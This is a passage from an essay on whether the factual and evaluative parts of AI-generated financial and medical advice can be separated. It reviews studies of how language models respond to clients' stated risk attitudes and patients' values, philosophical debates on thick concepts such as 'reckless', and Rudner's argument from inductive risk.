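By this standard the models moved their advice 2.4 to 3.3 times too far. The standard depends on assumptions that are hard to verify, mainly that a model shows its full response to a client's attitude when told that the answer is very reliable. The excess also shrinks if the answer is more reliable than the survey suggests. At a reliability of 0.8, which no single question known to Bakshi and colleagues has reached, six models still moved 1.3 to 1.5 times too far, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 was about right. The shift of 24 to 35 points doesn't depend on these assumptions or on the answer's reliability.

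The researchers also tried to steady the advice by telling the models that answers to the question are unreliable. This reduced the changes in advice a lot for some models but only a little for GPT-6.1 Sol. The models also moved everybody towards a middling portfolio and relied more on the client's age. For clients who had said they would take no financial risk, the recommended share in stocks rose from 4% to 22%.

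Asking the client worked far better. In a scripted test with 200 households, the client gave a new answer one level away from the previous one. When the models advised immediately, this moved the recommended share by 33.5 points on average. When an adviser first asked one fixed question about the change and the client replied that the new answer was a mistake, the difference fell to 1.9 points. When the client replied that the change was deliberate, the models still responded to it fully.

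This was a best case, as Bakshi and colleagues acknowledge. They supplied the question and wrote clear replies to it, whereas real clients may hesitate or give a third answer. Putting the same question and reply into a single prompt worked almost as well, so the benefit came from the information, not the conversation.

### How much of the client the advice uses

Ross and Lo studied how a client's whole profile affects the advice. They generated 1,000 synthetic clients whose characteristics varied almost independently of each other, and asked four OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, to build each client a portfolio from 20 investment products. They then fitted simple statistical models that predicted the portfolios from the clients' characteristics, to see which characteristics mattered.

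In most of the models, the client's stated risk tolerance accounted for 57 to 88% of the predictive weight. Age and investment timeline ranked far behind, and income had little effect. GPT-5.4 weighted the factors more evenly. Requiring the models to search the web reduced the concentration on risk tolerance in some asset classes and raised it slightly in others. It also made the GPT-5.4 family's portfolios more similar across clients.

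Ross and Lo argue that no suitable mapping from clients to portfolios should depend so heavily on a single characteristic. The main attraction of this objection is that they can make it without knowing the right portfolio. But the basic Merton formula would fail their test, since risk aversion is the only client characteristic it uses. An economist who trusted the formula would not object to a model that relied on the client's attitude to risk and ignored their age.

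The objection is stronger if one survey question is a poor measure of risk aversion, and stronger still if suitability includes capacity for loss. Two clients who give equally cautious answers shouldn't automatically get the same portfolio if one has a secure income and the other is about to lose their job. Regulators list age, liquidity needs and time horizon partly for this reason. The exact percentages also depend on how widely Ross and Lo varied each characteristic, so they don't measure how much weight any factor ought to get.

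### What patients say they want

Medical advice also needs to reflect the person's own values, and *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested whether models use them. The small experiment used two patient descriptions, one about cancer and one about heart symptoms. Basu made thirteen versions of each, one with no stated preference and twelve that each added a different statement, such as that quality of life mattered more than length of life, or that the patient would take higher risks for a chance of a better outcome. Four models (GPT-5.2, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) answered each version once, for a total of 104 trials.

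Each model gave a recommendation and rated how aggressive that recommendation was from 1 to 5. When the patient stated no preference, GPT-5.2 averaged 3.5, while Claude and Gemini averaged 2. The models therefore differed in how much treatment they recommended by default.

In every trial that included a statement of the patient's values and produced a readable answer, the models reported taking those values into account. Their scores moved by an average of 0.5 to 1.1 points from the version without a statement, or 13 to 27% of the 4-point maximum. Basu's text also gives the range as "3% to 7%", which does not match the paper's index. Dividing by 4 twice would produce those figures.

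Basu concludes that a model can reassure people that it has considered a patient's values while hardly changing its advice. That risk is real, but this experiment gives only weak evidence for it. Basu instructed the models to integrate stated preferences, and the acknowledgement was a true-or-false field that the models filled in themselves. The models also assigned the aggressiveness scores, and no clinician checked them.

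A shift of 13 to 27% may not be small either. A model that starts at 2 can move down only one point, which counts as 25% even if it has become as cautious as the scale allows. The average also includes four statements, such as wanting to hear every option, that Basu didn't expect to change how aggressive the treatment was. Some recommendations also shouldn't change much. A patient with chest pain may need the same test whether they care more about a long life or a comfortable one.

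The direction of the shifts is easier to interpret. Eight statements should have made treatment more or less aggressive. DeepSeek-R1 moved in the right direction on all eight, GPT-5.2 and Claude on six, and Gemini on five. One run on two cases can't show that these differences between models would last. Basu also tried six ways of prompting GPT-5.2 to use values better, and none produced a statistically significant improvement. Asking it to list the patient's values first slightly reduced its response to them.

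Bakshi and colleagues worry that financial advice follows the client's answer too closely, while Basu worries that medical advice doesn't follow the patient's statement closely enough. Both could be right, since the tasks and models were different. But neither study has an independent standard for how much the advice should have changed.

### Finding a preference or making one

Whether "too risky for you" is a fact about the client depends on whether the client's answer to a question about risk reports an attitude that already exists. Test theory treats the answer as a measurement of such an attitude, so the adviser's task is to estimate it, and asking more questions should improve the estimate. Bakshi and colleagues calculate that averaging the answers to three equally good questions would raise reliability from 0.47, for a single question, to 0.73.

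Many psychologists think people often construct a preference in response to being asked for one. In experiments that Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic published in 1971, people often chose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over a bet with a small chance of a large one, but set a higher selling price on the second. If they had a settled ranking, they made a mistake in one of the tasks or the method of asking changed their answer. The standard gamble has a similar weakness.

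If clients construct their preferences, the second answer in 2009 need not be a better or worse measure of the same attitude, because there may have been no exact level to measure. Averaging three answers would give a steadier number, but that wouldn't show that the number describes anything the client had in mind before the adviser asked.

The survey results don't decide between the two views. A correlation of 0.47 is too high if people invent their answers from nothing, but they could construct them each time from things that change slowly, such as temperament, income and past losses. A client who did this would have only a rough attitude to risk.

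A client's attitude to risk can be imprecise and still settle whether some advice is too risky. Suppose a client's answers on different days imply a risk aversion anywhere between 2 and 5. With the market figures above, the best share of stocks is then between 77% and 31%, and whether 60% is too risky has no definite answer. But putting all of the client's savings in stocks is too risky across the whole range, since that would be best only for someone with a risk aversion of about 1.5. Putting in 20% is not too risky anywhere in the range. A checker with only a rough idea of this client could grade advice to put in 100% or 20%, but not advice to put in 60%.

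The two views also disagree about when an adviser may correct the client. Someone who believes in a stable attitude thinks that discounting a surprising answer makes the advice more accurate. Bakshi and colleagues object to doing this for willingness to take risk, which they say is for the client to state. Age and wealth bear on the client's capacity, but predicting willingness from them treats the client's account of their own wishes as unreliable. Moving the client from 4% to 22% in stocks overrides a stated preference if they are cautious by conviction but corrects a mistake if they ticked the wrong box, and one answer cannot show which is the case.

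Regulators limit how far advisers can rely on clients' answers. FINRA generally lets brokers rely on what customers tell them, unless there are signs that the information is wrong or the customer is confused, and it expects firms to clarify objectives that appear inconsistent. ESMA goes further and tells firms not to rely unduly on self-assessment. It suggests asking clients how large a loss they would accept over a given period, instead of whether they are comfortable with risk. It also says that firms, not clients, are responsible for deciding what is suitable.

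These rules let an adviser correct a client without overriding them. An adviser can remind a client of a forgotten debt, or correct one who thinks a fund can't lose a third of its value. The client's willingness to take risk might then change, because it rested on a false belief. An adviser can also argue that a client is being too timid, just as Groll thinks a doctor can recognise a bad choice, as long as the client gets the final say. But quietly substituting a different level of risk would override the client, even if the adviser's guess is good.

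The way someone asks a clarifying question can change the answer, even if asking seems like the respectful option. "Did you mean to choose the cautious option?" may lead a hesitant client to abandon it. The ethicists Allen, Levy and Wilkinson, whom Basu quotes, warn that language models might subtly steer patients "toward certain value hierarchies" while the patients are still forming their views. ESMA is concerned about firms encouraging clients to revise their risk profiles so that an unsuitable product appears suitable, and suggests checking for changes made just before a recommended investment. The experiment by Bakshi and colleagues couldn't detect that kind of influence because they had written the clients' replies in advance.

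## Words that describe and evaluate at once

An adviser who knows how much a client is prepared to lose can still add a judgment through the choice of words. "This fund has more risk than you said you wanted" compares two amounts. "Putting your savings into this fund would be reckless" also implies that the investment is risky, since being reckless involves taking a risk, but it criticises the client as well. The sentence has no figure or word like "too" to separate the information from the criticism.

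Philosophers usually call words like "reckless" thick terms, a name that comes from Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). A thick term describes and evaluates at once. Someone who calls an act cruel, generous or reckless tells the listener roughly what sort of act it was and what to think of it. A thin term, such as "good" or "wrong", mainly evaluates, so "that was wrong" could be about a theft or a broken promise. *Disentangling the Thick Concept Argument* quotes Williams's remark that thick concepts "seem to express a union of fact and value". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought that the use of a thick concept is both "guided by the world" and "action-guiding". Whether an act is cruel depends on what happened, and the fact that an act would be cruel often gives someone a reason not to do it.

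Philosophers disagree about whether the description and the evaluation in a thick term are distinct parts that could in principle be separated. Separability is the view that they are. If it is true, a checker might be able to divide "this would be reckless" as neatly as the advice about strokes and bleeds, but otherwise may only be able to check the sentence as a whole.

### Rude and lewd

In 1958 the British philosopher Philippa Foot used the word "rude" to argue that a value judgment can follow from facts alone. She claimed that anyone who accepts that a guest's remark causes offence by indicating a lack of respect cannot consistently deny that the remark is rude. The premise looks factual, since an observer could establish it by watching the other guests, but the conclusion condemns the remark. If Foot was right, Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" closes for at least some words that both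 describe and evaluate, and a checker that confirmed the premise would also confirm a value judgment.

Opponents usually reply, following R. M. Hare, by running the same inference with a word whose judgment many people reject. With "lewd", the inference is that any overt sexual display is lewd, whatever is lewd is bad in a way, and so any overt sexual display is bad in a way. But someone who sees nothing wrong with sexual display can agree that a carnival is full of it and deny, without contradiction, that this makes the carnival bad. At most, they must accept that the carnival is "lewd" in some neutral sense. The same should then hold for "rude" and for advice. "You are putting half your savings into one company, so your plan is reckless, so it is bad in a way" won't persuade the company's founder, who accepts the premise but rejects the conclusion.

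Foot had a possible answer to this. A dried plum is a prune even if someone refuses to call it one. Perhaps a display is likewise lewd even if someone who dislikes the word won't use it. Both sides can therefore explain why people avoid the word. They disagree over whether badness is part of the meaning of "lewd" or only usually accompanies it.

### McDowell's outsider

In 1981 the philosopher John McDowell gave the best-known argument against separability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reconstructs it in three steps:

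1. Suppose a thick term consists of a purely descriptive part, which applies to exactly the same things as the whole term, plus an evaluation. Then someone could learn which things the term applies to without understanding the evaluation.
2. Nobody can learn which things the term applies to, well enough to deal with new cases, without understanding the evaluation.
3. So the term does not consist of such a descriptive part plus an evaluation.

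To support the second step, McDowell imagines a close-knit community with its own conception of some virtue. He thinks an outsider who doesn't try to see why the members admire it couldn't predict what they would say about a new case. *Shapelessness and predication supervenience* (Tsu 2012) gives the example of a grown man in China who puts on a colourful costume and dances for his aged parents. Local people would recognise this as filial piety. A foreigner could watch several of these performances, notice what they have in common, and still have no idea why the term applies. To understand why, the foreigner doesn't have to share the locals' admiration but must make some sense of it.

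The argument rules out only splits in which the descriptive part applies to exactly the same things as the thick term. So it counts against separability only if separabilists must accept descriptive equivalence, the claim that every thick term has such a description in wholly non-evaluative words. For "reckless", the description might be "accepts more than a 10% chance of losing half of one's savings". Nobody has a good record of finding such descriptions. This one wrongly includes someone who risks their savings by borrowing for a life-saving operation, and it leaves out someone who drives home drunk.

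### Taking "just" and "courageous" apart

In *From thick to thin*, Elstein and Hurka (2009) accept that nobody can apply an interesting thick term without making evaluations, but deny that this refutes separability. McDowell and Williams had assumed that a separabilist must analyse a thick term as a complete list of descriptive properties plus approval or disapproval. Elstein and Hurka grant that this analysis fits a derogatory word for Germans, which means "German" with condemnation added. They propose two other kinds of analysis for the words that matter in ethics.

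Some words that both describe and evaluate leave part of the description unspecified. On one analysis, to call a division of goods "distributively just" is to say that it is good and that it has some unspecified properties that make any division good. These must be properties that it has as a division of goods. Suppose two people earn $100 for a job on which one of them did three quarters of the work. An egalitarian thinks $50 each is just, and someone who thinks pay should follow effort thinks $75 and $25 is just. They mean the same thing by the word but disagree about which properties make a division good. But anyone who called the split "just" because a generous person had suggested it would be misusing the word.

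This explains why McDowell's outsider needs more than the descriptive part of "just", which specifies only that the word applies to divisions of goods. To predict which divisions a community will call just, the outsider must also know what the community thinks makes a division good. The philosopher Jonathan Dancy had objected to an earlier analysis of this kind, arguing that any descriptive meaning, however slight, could be the whole meaning of some neutral word. Elstein and Hurka agree that such a word is possible, but it would apply to every division of goods, including the unjust ones.

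Virtue words need another form of analysis, in which the description contains a value judgment. Elstein and Hurka contrast the Spartans who died at Thermopylae with a man who resists a robber's demand for "A nickel or your life". Both accept a risk of death, but the Spartans were courageous and the man is foolhardy, because Greek civilisation was worth dying for and a nickel isn't. So a courageous act is one that is good because the person accepts harm, or the risk of it, to achieve something whose goodness outweighs the harm. This analysis uses "good" both to praise the act and to evaluate its aim, and someone could judge the aim without having any notion of courage.

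That second judgment can be numerical. Elstein and Hurka take nepotism to be a stronger preference for one's own children's happiness than is appropriate. A parent who cares 20 times as much about their child's happiness as about a stranger's is nepotistic if the right ratio is 10 to 1, but not if it is 30 to 1. The ratio plays the same role as the one between bleeds and strokes, even though someone who says "nepotism" doesn't sound as if they are calculating.

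Critics can accept these analyses but deny that they get the order of explanation right. Perhaps people can tell that an aim is good in the relevant way only because they already recognise acts of courage. Elstein and Hurka reply that this may sometimes be how people find out that something is good, but it doesn't explain why it is good. On their view, the stand at Thermopylae was courageous because Greece was worth preserving. Elstein and Hurka describe their analyses as sketches and don't claim to have refuted every argument for inseparability.

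Even if the analyses are right that a thick term has two distinct parts, those parts don't give two statements to send to two assessors. The only fact in "this split is just" that can be checked separately is that it is a split, which hardly needs checking. A checker can do something useful only after a judge has supplied a general standard for what makes a split good, rather than a verdict on this split. If the judge says that equal shares are what matters, the checker can look up whether each person received $50. The result is again a conditional statement, "if equal shares are what matters, this split is just."

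### Meaning or use

Inseparabilists think no such analysis is possible, because a thick term has a single meaning that both describes and evaluates. They then have to explain how one meaning can do both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Debates about Thick Concepts and Their Significance* describes a proposal by Edward Harcourt and Alan Thomas, who compare thick terms to colours. Red is a way of being coloured, but nobody can define it as "coloured" plus some ingredient other than redness. Similarly, being brutal might be a way of being bad, with no separate descriptive ingredient to extract. The comparison is imperfect because an act can be both brutal and selfish, while nothing can be red and yellow all over. Rudeness is also sometimes harmless or even called for, while red things are always coloured.

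Even someone who thinks the descriptive and evaluative parts of a thick term can't be separated can accept that the term has factual requirements. A selfish act must involve putting oneself ahead of others in some way, and a reckless one must involve a risk. If an adviser calls a plan reckless, and the plan is to put money in a government-insured savings account, well within the insured limit, the adviser has misused the word, whatever anyone thinks about risk. A checker could therefore reject some uses of "reckless" on the facts alone, but it could never confirm one that way.

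Pekka Väyrynen, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on thick concepts, thinks instead that the evaluation belongs to the background that speakers normally take for granted, not to a thick term's meaning. Most people who call acts cruel disapprove of cruelty, and everyone knows this, so a listener assumes that the speaker disapproves. Much of his evidence comes from people who reject the values that usually go with a word. Someone who sees no merit in sexual restraint will avoid saying that Isolde is chaste, saying that she isn't, or asking whether she is. That is odd if approval is part of what "chaste" means, because asking a question doesn't normally commit the speaker to the corresponding statement. Asking whether Isolde is rich, for example, doesn't imply that she is.

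One reply from defenders of the rival view is that "chaste" means something approving, and that using the word at all also suggests that the speaker shares the approval. That suggestion would then be what remains when the word is used in a question or denial.

On Väyrynen's view, a plan could literally be reckless even if the speaker admires it, so a checker would only have to decide whether a neutral word applies. But Väyrynen also thinks that the neutral meaning of a thick term seldom has a neutral paraphrase, partly because it shifts with context, so the checker would have to apply "reckless" without a definition. The client would also still hear a criticism that the checker hadn't assessed.

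### Taking back the insult

Philosophers had defended these positions mostly by relying on their own sense of what sounds contradictory. *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive* (Willemsen and Reuter, 2021) reports an experiment that asked other people. The experiment relies on the difference between what a speaker says and what a speaker only suggests. "Zoe ate some of the cookies" suggests that she left some, but the speaker can add "I don't mean that she left any" without contradiction. "This is a couch, but I don't mean that it's furniture" is contradictory, because being furniture is part of what "couch" means. If the evaluation in "rude" is only suggested, a speaker should be able to take it back without contradiction.

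Willemsen and Reuter recruited 868 native English speakers online and analysed the answers of the 779 who passed a short training round on the word "contradict". Each person read only one type of sentence, in which a speaker, Sally, said something and then took part of it back. In the sentences with thick terms, for instance, Sally called Amy or her behaviour rude and added that she wasn't saying anything negative by this. Participants then rated whether Sally was contradicting herself, where 1 meant that she definitely wasn't and 9 that she definitely was. The thick terms included six negative ones, such as "cruel", "selfish" and "cowardly", and six positive ones, such as "generous", "honest" and "courageous".

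| What Sally took back | Average rating |
|---|---|
| A suggestion that depends on the situation ("this chocolate is good value", so we should buy it) | 2.70 |
| A suggestion that the words usually make ("some", so not all) | 3.04 |
| Praise of someone's behaviour | 5.98 |
| Praise of someone's character | 6.22 |
| Criticism of someone's character | 7.21 |
| Criticism of someone's behaviour | 7.29 |
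| Part of a word's meaning ("couch", so furniture) | 7.33 |

With positive and negative terms combined, the ratings for thick terms were much closer to those for parts of a word's meaning (0.6 to 0.7 points lower) than to those for suggestions (3.6 to 4 points higher). Willemsen and Reuter conclude that the results favour the view that the evaluation is part of a thick term's meaning, though neither side's prediction was exactly right.

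They hadn't found a theory that predicted the difference between praise and criticism, which had already appeared in *Separability and the Effect of Valence* (Willemsen and Reuter 2020). In that study, 205 people gave negative terms an average rating of 7.17 and positive terms 5.81. A follow-up with 399 people found that the positive words were more intense, which counts against the explanation that the negative words were simply stronger. Willemsen and Reuter think social norms explain the difference best. A negative word can damage someone's reputation, so people are less willing to let the speaker withdraw it. If that's right, some of the high rating for "rude" may reflect disapproval of Sally as well as the word's meaning.

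Väyrynen objects that the experiment tests only one way of taking an evaluation back. Few people accept "Isolde is chaste, but I'm not saying that's good in any way". But someone might say that the carnival was fun, though not lewd enough, and that they hope next year's will be lewder. If that is a literal use of "lewd", the word's meaning doesn't include disapproval. The researchers also acknowledge that some accounts that place the evaluation outside what a speaker literally says still predict that it will be hard to take back. And their results don't show whether the description and evaluation in thick terms can be separated, because inseparabilists also expect high ratings. An adviser who adds "no criticism intended" to a word like "reckless" probably won't remove the criticism.

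### Five words from advice

The experiment didn't include the words that advisers use most. "Reckless" is the clearest thick term among them, and Willemsen and Reuter list it as a typical one, since it describes a willingness to take risks and condemns it. Elstein and Hurka's analysis of "courageous" can be reversed to define "reckless", so that a reckless act is a bad act in which someone accepts a risk of harm for something not worth that risk. A checker can assess the size of the risk, but a judge has to decide whether the aim was worth it.

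"Prudent" is thick too, and the Stanford Encyclopedia lists "imprudent" among its examples. A prudent person takes care over the future, and the word normally praises them for it. But the praise may be easier to remove than the criticism in "reckless", as it was for the positive words in the experiments. The philosopher Simon Blackburn pointed out that "frugal" is a criticism of someone whose job is to provide hospitality. In the same way, "prudent" could be a criticism of a venture capitalist.

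"Appropriate" is at the other end of the scale. A treatment, a hat and a remark at a funeral can all be appropriate, but a listener can't infer from the word any feature they share. "Appropriate" is a thin term that depends on one or more unstated thresholds, such as the RAND panels' "sufficiently wide margin". The dispute about whether description and evaluation can be separated hardly applies to it, because it describes almost nothing. The same is true of "too" in "too risky".

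Whether "risky" and "safe" evaluate as well as describe is disputed. On one view, "risky" only describes. It means that the chance of loss is high, and what counts as high depends on the context, as with "tall". This would explain why an adviser can say "this fund is risky, and I don't mean that as a criticism" without sounding confused. The philosopher Möller disagreed in 2012, and argued that risk and safety are thick concepts, which describe and evaluate at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that this might help to show how risk and safety can be evaluative without being socially constructed.

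Elstein and Hurka's idea of a value judgment inside the description could reconcile the two. A risk is a chance of something bad, so a person has to know what is bad before they can list the risks. This is easy to miss with investments, because almost everyone agrees that losing money is bad. It's more obvious with medicine. A 10% chance of infertility is a serious risk for a patient who wants children, but a patient who is sure they don't may not count it as a risk at all. "Risky" would then depend on values without being a criticism, and "safe" would depend on value judgments about both what counts as harm and how small a chance of it is acceptable.

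| Word | What a checker could establish | What depends on values | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless | That the person took a risk, and how large it was | Whether the aim was worth it, and the criticism | Thick |
| Prudent | That the person took precautions | Whether they were worth the cost, and the praise | Thick |
| Appropriate | Almost nothing from the word alone | The goal, the exchange rate and the margin | Thin, with a hidden threshold |
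| Risky | The chance of each outcome | Which outcomes are bad, and how much is a lot | Disputed |
| Safe | The chance of each outcome | Which outcomes are bad, and how little is enough | Disputed |

Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen, in *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, found from large collections of text that "truly" and "really" often bring out the evaluation in an adjective, which helps to tell evaluative adjectives like "courageous" and "awful" from merely descriptive ones like "narrow". Their method might show which group a disputed word like "risky" resembles. It wouldn't show whether "risky" also describes, because it groups thick terms like "courageous" with thin ones like "awful".

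Another response to a disputed word is to give it a technical meaning. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li (2023), in *Making Intelligence*, cite Alexandrova and Fabian's observation that social scientists often do this to avoid arguments about what a thick concept covers. Some intelligence researchers, for example, replace "intelligence" with a statistical factor called *g*, which captures how far people who do well on one mental task also do well on others. Finance similarly measures risk by volatility, and RAND defined "appropriate" as a median rating of 7 to 9.

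A checker can apply the technical meaning of "risk" without any view on what matters, but choosing that definition still involves a value judgment. Volatility, for example, counts an unexpected gain as risk just as it does an unexpected loss. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li make a similar point about *g*, the general intelligence factor. It doesn't settle which abilities are worth testing, and people have used intelligence tests to decide which children receive a more academic education. A study of what raises people's well-being also combines facts with a value judgment, as "this treatment is appropriate" does. Even if its statistics are sound, someone who disagrees with the researchers about what well-being is can reject the conclusion without disputing any measurement.

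### What a classifier learns

A developer might give up on definitions and train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to label new ones. Suppose people read 10,000 descriptions of financial decisions and mark which were reckless, and the classifier learns to predict their answers. It doesn't need a definition of "reckless" if the reckless decisions share a feature it can detect.

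Many philosophers doubt that evaluative words work this way. Margaret Little pointed out that kicking a dog, making fun of someone who is easily hurt or leaving a person off a party's guest list can be cruel, while the pain of a spinal tap isn't. She thought nobody could state what the cruel acts have in common without using the idea of cruelty. The general claim, called shapelessness, is that the things an evaluative word applies to share no pattern that anyone could state without evaluation. Roberts (2011), in *Shapelessness and the Thick*, argues that anyone who thinks thick concepts are irreducibly thick has to accept this claim.

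Väyrynen's *Shapelessness in Context* distinguishes a weak form of the claim from a strong one. The weak form is that the meaning of "cruel" doesn't contain a non-evaluative pattern. That wouldn't be a problem for a classifier, which looks for patterns rather than definitions. Chemists discovered that water is H2O even though the meaning of "water" didn't contain H2O. The strong form is that there is no non-evaluative pattern to discover.

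Väyrynen knows of no direct argument for the strong form. Its supporters infer it from the difficulty of predicting new uses of a word from a description of the old ones. But he thinks the same difficulty arises with "painful", since people may be unable to say what all pains have in common without mentioning pain. If so, the difficulty isn't specific to values. That undermines some large conclusions about ethics, but it doesn't help the developer, whose classifier would still have no pattern to find.

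Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000) that there must be a pattern. According to Tsu's account of their reasoning, people learn a word from a limited number of examples and then apply it to new cases, and other speakers mostly agree with them. The best explanation is that the examples share something that learners pick up. It may be a long list of alternative features, and nobody may be able to write it down. They think it would be incredible for people to agree as much as they do about which actions are right if those actions had nothing in common except being called right.

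Tsu collects several replies. If the pattern is enormously complicated, it isn't clear how people with limited minds could learn it. Learners may instead pick up the features of typical cases. The psychologist Eleanor Rosch found that people take longer to recognize a penguin as a bird than to recognize a robin as one, which suggests that they compare it with a typical bird rather than look for a feature that all birds share. Or the unity may come from the people who use the word, who group different acts together because they share interests and feelings. A learner who doesn't understand those interests and feelings wouldn't see why the acts belong together.

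The complaint about complexity has less force for a classifier, which can pick up patterns that no person could state, but the point about typical cases has more force. A classifier that had learned only what recklessness usually looks like would do well on a test drawn from the same collection of decisions, because most of the test cases would be typical. Suppose nearly everyone in the collection who borrowed against their house did so to buy shares, and the labellers called it reckless. Then someone borrows against their house to pay for their daughter's experimental cancer treatment. The chance of getting anything for the money may be the same, but the aim is different, and by Elstein and Hurka's analysis the aim determines whether the act was reckless. The classifier's success with the earlier cases doesn't show that it has learned to take the aim into account.

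A language model is better placed than McDowell's outsider because it learns from text in which people constantly praise, blame and explain themselves. It might well handle the cancer case as most readers would. That success wouldn't refute shapelessness, since the model hasn't worked from non-evaluative descriptions alone. McDowell's outsider could also learn to predict the community's verdicts by trying to understand what its members care about, without coming to care about it too.

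A classifier that predicts every new label correctly has only matched its labellers. Väyrynen notes that competent users of a word can be wrong about what it applies to, even when they all agree. The labellers may also be an unusual group. Suppose one developer takes labels from a bank's compliance department and another from people who have founded companies. Each classifier might predict its own group's answers 95% of the time, but the two would probably disagree about a woman who puts her savings into her own start-up. Their accuracy scores wouldn't show which was right. Pooling the labels would produce a third set of answers that depended on how many people came from each group.

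The claim that a bank's compliance staff would call the woman's plan reckless is factual, and a good classifier can check it without a judgment about what matters. But an adviser who tells her the plan is reckless isn't predicting what the staff would say. She could accept that prediction and still think the staff and the adviser are wrong about what would justify risking her company.

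## Value judgments inside the factual part

If a classifier predicts the compliance staff's answers correctly 95% of the time, someone has to decide whether that is accurate enough before marking "the staff would call this plan reckless" as true. Every claim a checker handles requires the same decision, including plain claims about funds and drugs. If the decision depends on how much errors matter, the factual part of advice still contains value judgments even after extraction.

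A claim in the factual part of a recommendation need not evaluate anything. "The drug causes 8 major bleeds a year per 1,000 patients" is a purely factual proposition, and Snare observed that Hume's Law assumes that such propositions exist. Any value judgment is made when someone accepts the claim as established.

### How sure is sure enough

The best-known argument for this comes from Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. He wasn't satisfied with the usual reasons for thinking that science involves values. Scientists need values to choose which problems to study, but they do that before the research starts. Their hopes may also affect their results, but then they are doing the job badly. Rudner wanted to show that even a perfect scientist makes value judgments:

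1. Scientists, as scientists, accept and reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so accepting one means deciding that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad a mistake would be.
4. So scientists, as scientists, make value judgments.

People rightly want to be very sure that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, but they can accept weaker evidence that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists were that the first atomic bomb wouldn't start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and why they thought that was sure enough. The philosopher Carl Hempel later called the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one "inductive risk".

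The treatment threshold works here too, with a claim in place of a treatment. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, A the cost of accepting it if it is false, and R the cost of rejecting it if it is true. Correct decisions cost nothing. By the same reasoning as before, accepting the claim is better when

p > A / (A + R).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the bar is 0.5. If wrong acceptance is 19 times as bad, it is 19/20, or 0.95.

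Suppose the evidence makes it 90% likely that a new tablet doesn't interact with a patient's blood thinner. A checker that requires a probability of at least 50% passes the claim, and one that requires 95% fails it. Neither has made a factual mistake, since both use the same 90% estimate. If wrongly accepting the claim is 19 times as bad as wrongly rejecting it, accepting has an expected loss of 0.1 × 19 = 1.9, against 0.9 for rejecting, so the stricter checker is right.

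Using the same threshold for every claim still involves a value judgment. A threshold of 0.8 is correct only if accepting a false claim is four times as bad as rejecting a true one, and it's hard to see why that would be true of both bus timetables and drug interactions. A language model that decides whether search results "support" a claim also applies a threshold, even if nobody knows what it is.

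In *Inductive risk*, Dressel derives a more general threshold that also counts the benefits of being right and weights scientific and other consequences separately. Suppose wrongly accepting a claim and wrongly rejecting it are equally bad for science, but wrong acceptance is 19 times as bad for patients. A scientist who cares only about the science should use a threshold of 0.5. One who weights science and patients equally should count wrong acceptance as 10 times as bad, the average of 1 and 19. The threshold is then 10/11, or about 0.91, and the 90% claim narrowly fails.

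### Borderline slides

The consequences of error can matter well before anyone accepts a conclusion. Douglas's *Values in Science* describes a study in which researchers gave rats various doses of dioxin, an environmental contaminant, for two years and then examined their livers for cancer. Toxicologists evaluated the same slides three times over 12 years and disagreed about some of them. Repeating the study with a better method would have cost millions of dollars.

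A few slides can change a study's conclusion, as an invented example shows. Suppose 25 of 100 rats dosed with dioxin have liver cancer, compared with 15 of 100 undosed rats. If dioxin had no effect, chance would still produce a gap at least that large about 4% of the time. Many fields count anything under 5% as significant, so the researchers report that dioxin raises the cancer rate. Now suppose three of the 25 slides were borderline and a second pathologist calls them benign. With 22 cancers against 15, that probability rises to about 10%, and the researchers report no significant effect.

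Someone worried about public health has a reason to count borderline slides as cancer, and someone worried about needless regulation has a reason not to. The 5% significance level is also a choice. Rudner quotes a statistics textbook's remark that there is "nothing sacred" about the customary levels. A checker that searches for "dioxin causes liver cancer in rats" will probably find the published conclusion but not the decisions about borderline slides or the significance level.

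Douglas thinks values may help decide how much evidence is enough but must not serve as evidence. A scientist who thinks a false alarm about dioxin would be costly can ask for stronger proof of harm, but the cost of regulating dioxin is no reason to believe it is harmless. One sign that values are only setting the standard of proof is that the scientist's view changes as new evidence comes in.

### Reporting the odds

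Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, accepted most of Rudner's reasoning but drew the opposite conclusion. If accepting a hypothesis requires knowing how bad a mistake would be, scientists shouldn't accept hypotheses at all, because they don't know what people will do with them. Suppose tests make it probable that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. The probability might be high enough to justify inoculating monkeys but not children. Accepting or rejecting the hypothesis can't suit both the vet and the doctor, so Jeffrey would have the scientist give them the same probability and let each decide.

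If this works, it rescues the clean split. The checker would report 90% and the judge, or the patient, would supply the costs.

Rudner had anticipated the reply, arguing that a scientist who determines that the probability is 90% accepts the hypothesis that it is 90%, and so still has to decide whether the evidence for that is strong enough. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept any hypotheses, including those about probabilities. Douglas has objected that every probability would then need another probability to support it, without end.

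In practice the series ends quickly. The probability that dioxin causes cancer depends partly on how likely the pathologists are to have misread the slides, and researchers can stop there with a rough estimate, which is often good enough. If the tablet's 90% should have been 88%, a patient who requires 95% will refuse it either way. Only a patient whose threshold lies between 88% and 90% would decide differently. Reporting probabilities therefore greatly reduces the influence of judgments about how bad an error would be, but doesn't always eliminate it.

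Jeffrey also admitted that nobody had a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines such probabilities, and that in practice scientists don't report them. Physics books present Maxwell's equations as the basic laws of electricity and magnetism, without saying how probable they are. He thought these difficulties might be fatal to his own proposal but couldn't save the view that scientists accept hypotheses.

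### Believing without acting

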